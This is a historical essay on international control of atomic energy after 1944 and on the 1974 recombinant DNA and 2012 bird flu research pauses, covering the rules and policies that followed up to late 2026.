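Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. The president of the Royal Society had feared that Churchill would not understand Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". The meeting was a disaster, and Churchill hardly let Bohr explain himself. Roosevelt was much warmer when he met Bohr on 26 August, and promised to raise the matter with Churchill. But when the two leaders met in September, they rejected informing the world about the atomic project with a view to international control. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill told his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, that Bohr ought to be confined.

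The suspicion arose largely from a letter in which the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza invited Bohr to the Soviet Union. Bohr had declined, in a reply he wrote with help from the British secret service. He had also discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had no clearance to know about it.

Bohr would probably have failed to persuade Churchill even if he had spoken more clearly and had no Russian friends. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill wanted Britain and America to keep the bomb to themselves and use it to secure the peace. He and Roosevelt had already agreed in August 1943 that neither country would tell anyone else about the project without the other's consent, which gave Churchill a veto over the disclosure Bohr wanted.

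Secrecy also kept Roosevelt from getting good advice. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Vannevar Bush, who ran the American wartime research office, described a White House meeting a few days after the agreement. Bush believed that Bohr favoured British and American control of the bomb after the war, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr had proposed. Bush himself feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he did not tell the president because Cherwell was in the room. Roosevelt did not show any of his advisers the agreement. After his death, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a copy.

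Bush and the chemist James Conant gave Stimson their own analysis that September. They expected the Soviet Union to be able to build a bomb in three or four years, and suggested sharing all the basic science through an international organisation with access to laboratories and plants worldwide. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt.

### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed *The Franck Report*, a secret report on the bomb's political consequences (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They considered how the United States might protect itself without an international agreement and found no good way to do it.

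Franck and colleagues argued that keeping the discoveries secret would work for a few years at most. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and after the war the project's scientists would scatter to universities. Buying up the world's uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and almost certainly had large deposits. Building more bombs than anyone else would still leave American cities exposed to a surprise attack. They calculated that a country with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy the industry and most of the population across 500 square miles. The only protection they could think of was to disperse the cities.

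The Franck Report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the existing American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The Franck Report's best-known recommendation followed from this forecast. If the government hoped for an international agreement, it should first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on a Japanese city would make it hard to persuade other countries that America could be trusted to give the weapon up. If the government thought agreement unlikely, it had reason to put off even a demonstration, because the arms race would begin as soon as others knew that the bomb worked. The report therefore opposed an early attack in either case.

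They also outlined two ways to enforce an agreement. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, which would be simple but would rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium. That would require more trust, and the accounts would become harder to keep once reactors were turning one material into another. Producers might also "denature" the fuel by mixing in another isotope that made it useless for weapons. A country that broke the agreement would then need two or three years to develop a way to purify it.

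James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington on 12 June. Nine days later the Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, reaffirmed its support for using it against Japan, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Its scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, were four of the project's leading physicists, and they wrote in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They leaned towards the view that military use would improve the prospects for peace, but said they had no special competence in politics. Officials later inked out parts of the Franck Report.

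The committee accepted a small part of what Bohr had wanted. At the urging of Oppenheimer and others, it recommended telling the Soviets about the bomb and perhaps suggesting future talks. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, President Truman mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not mention talks. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so the disclosure Churchill had feared would have told him little. Nobody can know, though, whether hearing about it from his allies a year earlier would have made him more willing to negotiate.

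### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

After Hiroshima, international control of atomic energy quickly went from an idea in secret memoranda to official policy. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, although it had put the subject last on the agenda for that month's talks, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

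The American government still needed a plan to present, so in January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which handed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency, led them. Three others were company executives, and the fifth was Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb and had to teach the rest how the bomb worked. They at first expected only to list options, but over seven weeks they agreed on a plan, which *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) offered as "a place to begin".

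The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. If each country ran its own uranium plants for peaceful purposes, a government could learn to make bomb material without breaking any rule, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended to do with the material. Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police powers offered little hope of security.

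The consultants then divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. They classed mining uranium, producing bomb material and developing weapons as dangerous, because each was a step towards a bomb. They classed medical research, small research reactors and power stations running on denatured fuel as safe. A new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run all the dangerous activities, while countries and private companies could pursue the safe ones under licence and inspection.

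Under this arrangement, inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions, because any government that owned a uranium mine or separation plant would be in violation, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also do its own research, including research on explosives, so that its staff understood the technology at least as well as anyone who might try to cheat.

Because the authority would have no army to stop a government from seizing the plants on its territory, the consultants proposed spreading the plants among countries in a "strategic balance". A seizure would be obvious immediately and would warn other governments that the country might be preparing to build bombs. Those governments would have comparable plants on their own soil and could respond before the first country converted its plants to make weapons. The plan was meant to keep any country from gaining a decisive advantage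 if the agreement collapsed.

The weakest technical point was denaturing. The consultants relied on it to make power stations safe enough to leave in national hands, but Zaidi and Dafoe say it does not work as the consultants believed. Without it, ordinary power stations would have counted as dangerous, and the authority would have had to own far more of the industry.

The transition to international control was politically difficult. The United States would hand over knowledge and facilities in stages, beginning with what other governments needed to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this first disclosure might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. The United States would share how to build a bomb last. International control would begin with raw materials, then extend to industrial plants and finally to explosives. The plan required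 the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but did not specify when.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a messenger for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan in important ways. He opened his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) quotes this line in an account of the plan and its failure.

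Baruch wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. Under his proposal, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could not use their veto to protect a violator. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would only license or inspect. The first step would be a survey of each country's uranium resources, so Soviet leaders would have to reveal secret information before the United States gave up much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process after the survey and lose little.

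The original plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode. Baruch's concern about enforcement was reasonable, since the consultants had not explained what would happen to a government that ignored the warnings. But the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in most UN bodies, and Baruch was asking it to accept punishment by a majority led by the United States.

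Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative five days later. Countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, but the Security Council would oversee both and the veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it would have lost them before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

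At the end of December 1946, the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Despite this vote, the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also block it in the Security Council. Talks continued for years without result. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the United States and four other governments issued a joint statement on the deadlock. According to Groff (2019), this stalemate contributed to the arms race.

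### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had several sufficient causes. The usual candidates, which differ a good deal in importance, are mistrust, the order of concessions, the veto and Stalin's determination to have a bomb.

The veto was probably the least important disagreement, though Baruch spent much of his effort on it. If a major power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat whatever the Security Council decided. Even if Baruch had given way on the veto, the United States and the Soviet Union would still each have wanted the other to disarm or open up to inspection first.

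Mistrust grew quickly in the months before the vote. In February 1946 newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States, and the American diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing against cooperation. Disputes over Iran and Turkey followed. By mid-1946 American leaders were continuing the talks mainly to win a propaganda contest, and historians think Soviet leaders were doing the same. But Oppenheimer and his colleagues had designed their plan for governments that distrusted one another. Mistrust can explain why the governments stopped trying to agree, but some arrangement might still have satisfied them.

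The order of concessions was a harder problem. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would reveal its resources first, and under Gromyko's the United States would disarm first. Neither country could easily undo its first step if the other then backed out. A more flexible American plan of December 1945 would have let countries begin a later stage before completing the previous one. Byrnes presented it in Moscow, but the Soviets agreed only to set up the commission. This is some evidence that better sequencing would not have saved the talks, though Byrnes never negotiated the details with the Soviets.

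American leaders would also have made a better offer if they had known how short their monopoly would be. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret American programme to buy up uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the programme controlled 97% of world output. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard had disagreed with him, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case properly, and Groves convinced Truman. Baruch and his team thought that America would remain dominant for decades without a deal, so they saw little reason to concede more.

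Secrecy also hid the size of the American arsenal. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Most of the officials who opposed giving up the monopoly did not know how small the arsenal was. The monopoly lasted less than three years after the vote.

Even a generous American offer might not have secured Soviet agreement. The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up his atomic programme, which continued throughout the talks. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) stresses that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered, the details of the plan made no difference. But his continued programme does not prove that he was. A government that only feared the talks would fail would also have kept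 working on a bomb, and the United States itself kept building bombs while it negotiated.

Soviet determination and the dispute over sequence are the strongest explanations, and the evidence does not clearly show which mattered more. Bohr's proposal to approach Stalin before the bomb was used, while the alliance still held, is the only one that nobody tried.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

The public could not take part in these decisions before August 1945 because they did not know the bomb existed. The scientists then moved quickly to inform them. By the end of the year, the scientists had formed several groups to campaign for international control, and about thirty scientists had gone to Washington to lobby politicians and journalists. They also founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of the bomb's effects.

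The atomic scientists' movement had considerable influence on policy. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan contained many of its ideas, and the plan's most important technical proposals came from Oppenheimer. Public support for international control also put pressure on Truman, who committed himself to the principle before Byrnes could try to obtain anything from Moscow in exchange.

Public opinion was inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In October only 17% supported control through the Security Council, but 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. The scientists had persuaded people that the danger was real but had much less success winning support for a particular institution.

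Many politicians thought the atomic scientists naive. Kennan said one group was as politically innocent as six-year-old girls, and Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". The scientists' foreign contacts and generally progressive politics also made them easy to accuse of disloyalty. After the spy story broke in February 1946, some became less willing to speak out for international control.

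The scientists' clearest victory was in domestic law. In October 1945 Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which had the army's support and would have given the military a strong role in atomic energy. Many scientists opposed it and backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put the field under civilian control. They nearly lost when a spy scandal, which Groves may have leaked, increased public support for military control and Truman withdrew his backing for the civilian version. But Congress passed an amended McMahon bill, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. A five-member civilian commission took over the army's laboratories and plants in January 1947.

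The Act did not give the scientists everything they wanted. It gave the armed forces a formal committee to advise the commission. It also imposed severe secrecy on atomic information, although many of the scientists had begun their campaign by arguing that secrecy could not protect the country. The secrecy applied even to Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

### Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the treaty

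The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, the year Britain tested its first bomb. By then the United States had more than a hundred atomic weapons, and by 1959 it had more than 10,000. It was too late to create an institution before the technology spread, so governments looked for ways to limit how much further it would go.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Congress loosened the secrecy rules the next year, which allowed American companies to sell reactors abroad. The United States wanted friendly countries to get the benefits of nuclear energy from it rather than from the Soviet Union.

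Atoms for Peace reversed an important part of the 1946 plan. Lilienthal's group had wanted an international body to own the most dangerous plants. Under Atoms for Peace, national governments would own reactors and nuclear material in exchange for promises about their use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the agency as much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. The IAEA owned no mines or enrichment plants, and could inspect only what governments had agreed to let it see. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept such a weak agency because neither had to give up a weapon or open its own bomb factories.

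France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The possible spread of nuclear weapons worried both American and Soviet leaders. The two governments had been unable to agree on giving up their own weapons, but they found it easier to agree on stopping other countries from getting them.

Governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being, but promised not to help other countries get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

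India refused to join a treaty that divided countries in this way, and its first nuclear test showed the danger of sharing technology before controls were strong. Canada had agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water needed to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not exist when the agreement was made and had no right to inspect the reactor later. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974.

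India called its 1974 nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise of peaceful use. The United States had spent years promoting such explosions under Project Plowshare, which made India's claim harder to dismiss. Canada still rejected India's interpretation and ended nuclear cooperation with the country.

Trager reports that some critics argue that offering peaceful technology has led countries to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. A civilian programme gives a government trained staff, equipment and material that make a bomb easier to build later. But the offer also gave many governments a reason to accept inspections, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many governments also had allies who promised to defend them, or decided that a bomb was too expensive.

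### What physical bottlenecks contributed

Those who tried to control atomic energy looked for something scarce that a bomb programme needed. Groves chose uranium ore, but it was too common for a monopoly to last. The Soviet Union found supplies in eastern Europe and on its own territory, much as Franck and colleagues had predicted. The attempt to monopolise uranium mainly gave American leaders false confidence.

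Turning the ore into bomb material was a much better bottleneck. It took large plants, many specialists and a great deal of money. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe report an estimate that the Soviet economy was only about fourteen times the project's cost. A big country could therefore afford a bomb, but a criminal group could not. These requirements kept the number of possible builders small and gave inspectors particular buildings and materials to check. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that advanced chips will serve as a similar bottleneck for AI.

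The difficulty of making bomb material slows the spread of weapons only if countries do not sell one another the means to make it. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their common export rules, published in 1978, called for particular restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. Lilienthal's group had wanted to put such plants under international ownership in 1946.

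## Recombinant DNA and bird flu, two research pauses

By the mid-1970s an ordinary university laboratory could do genetic engineering, which had no bottleneck like the uranium enrichment plant. Almost the only people who knew enough to worry were the biologists doing the work. In 1974 and again in 2012, biologists halted some of their own experiments while they and their governments considered what rules to apply. The first pause led to a system of oversight that still operates. After the second, the American government issued a series of policies, each replacing or adding to the last, and by mid-November 2026 it had not fully implemented the newest.

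### The Berg letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA whenever it divides and may make the protein the DNA codes for. Drug companies now produce human insulin this way. In the 1970s the usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people, and he postponed the experiment.

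The technique soon became much easier, and in 1973 other researchers asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into its hazards. Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and their open letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Its eleven signatories, including Berg and Baltimore, asked scientists not to start two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the dangers. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in other work with animal DNA.

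They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and draft guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. The pause therefore began with a plan for ending it. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

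### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists, several lawyers and a group of journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The scientists disagreed sharply about the danger of recombinant DNA research because they had almost no data. On the evening before the last session, the lawyers explained that researchers and universities might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. By many accounts, this made it easier to agree on rules.

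The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) acknowledged that the hazards were hard to evaluate but concluded that most of the work should proceed with safeguards. Researchers were to design containment into every experiment and match it to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The conference also agreed to put off some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

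NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, released on 23 June 1976, that combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and had four levels. P1 required ordinary good practice at an open bench, P3 required restricted access and inward airflow, and P4 required a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust. Biological containment uses organisms too weak to survive if they escape, and had three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain. EK2 required bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals or people to confirm that weakness.

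The NIH committee ranked experiments that inserted random fragments of monkey DNA into *E. coli* near the top of the scale, because primate cells are more likely than other cells to carry viruses that can infect humans. Researchers could do these experiments in a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or in a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, so a safer organism partly made up for a less secure laboratory. The same experiment with frog DNA generally needed only P2 and EK2.

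These rankings were educated guesses, and the advisory committee could revise them. In 1977 a meeting of infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen, whatever DNA it carried. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears, using bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some injected material caused infections, but it was far less infectious than the virus itself. Critics said that a small risk remained and that one virus could not represent all viruses.

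NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with the standard strain, including the one with monkey DNA. The first rules were probably too strict, but they were corrigible in Collingridge's sense, and NIH changed them once it had the evidence.

Each institution doing the research also needed a biosafety committee to review it, and could lose its NIH funding if it broke the rules. At first nearly everyone on the national advisory committee was a scientist. The 1978 revision added more nonscientists to that committee and required the local committees to include people from outside the institution.

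### The Cambridge review board

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of the university's biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected, and a local weekly newspaper reported the dispute. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban the research. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, residents crowded into City Hall and listened to professors and deans from Harvard and MIT.

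After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, which sided with the activists. Researchers could continue lower-risk experiments. The council later extended the moratorium while it waited for advice from the new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

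The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. Many people recommended a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected this because it would set up antagonistic positions within the board. He instead appointed residents who had taken no part in the dispute and had never done biological research. According to Cambridge Day, there were seven, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician, an urban development scholar and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company.

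They met twice a week for four months and ran themselves like a jury, hearing scientists from both sides before reaching a verdict. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines and some additional rules. Wald and the molecular biologist Matthew Meselson disagreed about the research, but both praised the board to The Harvard Crimson, and Wald singled out how well it had educated itself.

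The council made the board's recommendations law in February 1977. The ordinance required every institution to write a manual of its procedures and train all laboratory staff in preventing accidents. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review the manuals. Laboratories also had to check the purity of their bacterial strains and try to monitor whether the organisms survived in their workers' guts. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that 14 of 17 proposed amendments passed. The final vote was unanimous, with even Vellucci supporting the ordinance.

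Cambridge kept its rules after the panic subsided. When companies wanted to manufacture products with recombinant DNA, the council revived the dormant board (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). It extended the ordinance to industry the next year, when companies were following the NIH guidelines only voluntarily. The city committee still exists under a slightly different name (Cambridge Public Health Department, 2022, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*), and Cambridge has become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies even without the city's clear local rules, which some people credit for drawing them there.

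Cambridge is better evidence for early public involvement than most later citizens' panels, because the council had the power to stop the work and was waiting for the board's answer. The case also weakens the objection that lay people cannot judge technical risks. However, Sullivan's method let one official choose the board's members. The board also started from a federal rulebook, without which seven residents would have had to invent a containment system in four months.

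### Criticisms of Asilomar

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed in regulation but says its wider implications remain controversial. One complaint is that scientists chose the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that they had been making public policy in private. They had a professional interest in resuming the work, and they defined the problem as the safety of laboratory organisms, which they were best qualified to discuss. The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut has argued that scientists had already decided which questions mattered by the time the public joined the debate.

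Defenders reply that in 1974 nobody else knew enough to raise the alarm, and that the scientists raised it openly, against their own short-term interest. The scientists invited reporters, and NIH held a public hearing on its draft guidelines in 1976. This is a fair defence of how the process began, but a weaker one of what followed, since Cambridge residents learned about the planned laboratory from a newspaper and had to demand a say.

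The organisers also deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Berg later defended this choice, saying the participants had only a few days and could not have settled those questions. A broader agenda might well have prevented any agreement. But no comparable meeting followed to take up the postponed topics, and the success of the safety rules made it easier to treat the whole matter as closed.

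The omission of weapons looks worst in hindsight. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years secretly set up Biopreparat, a large organisation to develop weapons using the new genetics. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The usual reply, which is probably true, is that a meeting of molecular biologists could not have stopped a secret state programme. That also means the claim that everyone observed the moratorium can apply only to open research.

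Other critics thought Asilomar did too much. James Watson, who signed the Berg letter, later regretted signing it and called the alarm baseless. No one has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, but that may be because the rules worked or because they were never needed. The relaxation of the rules after 1978 suggests that Watson was right about the risk for most experiments. He could not have known that in 1974, though, and the delay was short.

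Scientists, ethicists, security specialists and others met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. This time the organisers included pathogen research and biological weapons, along with artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, in effect accepting the complaint about what the first meeting omitted. Unlike the scientists of 1975, the participants had no moratorium to lift and no funding agency waiting to turn their conclusions into rules, so agreement was less urgent and mattered less.

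### Bird flu and the publication dispute

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The virus seldom spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Each team had made a version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve to cause a pandemic. NIH had funded both projects, and no federal policy had required a special review of the danger beforehand.

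The government's biosecurity advisory board recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication said health officials needed to know which changes in wild viruses to look for. Satisfying both sides would have required giving the complete papers only to legitimate researchers, and no system for doing that existed. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, favoured eventually publishing the papers in full. The advisory board reversed itself at the end of March 2012 after seeing revised papers, voting 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers were published by June.

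On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work of this kind, but it lasted until January 2013. The disputed experiments were already finished, and the researchers presented the pause partly as time to explain the benefits of their work. They did not specify what evidence or rules had to be in place before they resumed. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reported that researchers were going back to work just as the government was announcing new funding requirements.

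The dispute over publication was part of a larger one about whether anyone should do the experiments at all. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier, accounting for his laboratory's precautions, calculated that a worker would become infected and pass the virus to others less than once in 33 billion years. Both estimates depended on judgments about human error and about how well results in ferrets predict spread among people. Nobody could directly test whether the ferret results applied to people without infecting them with a potential pandemic virus.

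### Policies that replaced one another

The American government began writing rules during the debate. Its policy of 29 March 2012 told agencies to review the research they funded on certain pathogens. If milder precautions were not enough, the government could classify the work or withdraw its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). In February 2013, officials added special funding rules for H5N1 and proposed that universities conduct their own reviews. The final university rules of September 2014 covered 15 pathogens and toxins, and The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* says they required federally funded scientists to alert their institutions to possible misuse.

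Within weeks the government decided that these reviews were not enough. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu that summer, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. In October 2014 the government paused funding for "gain-of-function" research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Such research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the pause covered changes that could make these viruses more deadly or more contagious. The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH's parent department began to review proposed experiments case by case. The department reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years and did not name the reviewers, so outsiders could not tell whether the system was working.

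The COVID-19 pandemic turned this specialist dispute into a political one, because some people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy would have brought more studies under special review, but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

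On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for its replacement and for a halt to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*. In June it ended support for projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest. Lipsitch gave the order cautious support, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health also cited experts who thought its vague wording could stop useful, low-risk research.

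The White House had 120 days to produce the replacement and missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States Government's new policy (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such work, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the policy rules out experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

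A single independent board must review research that could only "potentially" lead to one of these outcomes and check that the plan avoids the prohibited kind. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. If a project unexpectedly becomes prohibited research, they must stop and tell their funder within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

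Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, which missed anything new. The 2026 definition avoids this weakness but is much harder to apply. A company developing an antibiotic, for instance, may expose bacteria to the drug to learn how quickly resistance appears. Whether that work is banned, reviewable or neither depends on how likely an official thinks it is to cause serious harm. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears the broad categories will hinder responses to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, said the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

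The policy also does not restrict most private research. It only encourages companies and foundations that take no federal money to comply, and the government concedes that stopping them would require a new law. According to the Government Accountability Office, members of Congress introduced bills in early 2025 to ban funding for some of this research or create an independent oversight board.

Much of the system had yet to be put in place in mid-November 2026. The independent board was due by 18 October, detailed guidance from funding agencies by 17 November, and the institutions' review bodies by 16 January 2027. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, the research that NIH had identified in 2025 was still paused until the agency set its own requirements.

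In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed replacing the older guidelines that came out of Asilomar. The existing guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory working with an unmodified dangerous virus may fall outside them. The draft would also cover natural pathogens, and would apply to all such research at any institution that takes NIH money, whoever paid for the project. It would keep the local biosafety committees. Comments closed on 19 October, and the existing guidelines remain in force until NIH adopts a final version.

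### Why only the first pause produced a lasting institution

The two cases differed most in whether research could settle the safety question. In 1974 biologists feared that useful experiments might have a dangerous side effect, and they could test this by studying weakened bacteria and mice. As the evidence came in, the two sides disagreed less. In the bird flu experiments the dangerous virus was the intended result, so more research could not show that it was harmless. Containment was adequate protection against accidental release, but publishing the results might help someone make the virus deliberately, which containment could not prevent.

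Researchers in the two cases also had different incentives. Thousands of biologists wanted to use recombinant DNA, and accepting rules was the fastest way to resume research, whereas only a few laboratories wanted to make flu viruses more transmissible. Other scientists could oppose the flu work without harming their careers, while those few laboratories had strong reasons to defend it. Even a well-designed process might have failed to reconcile the two groups.

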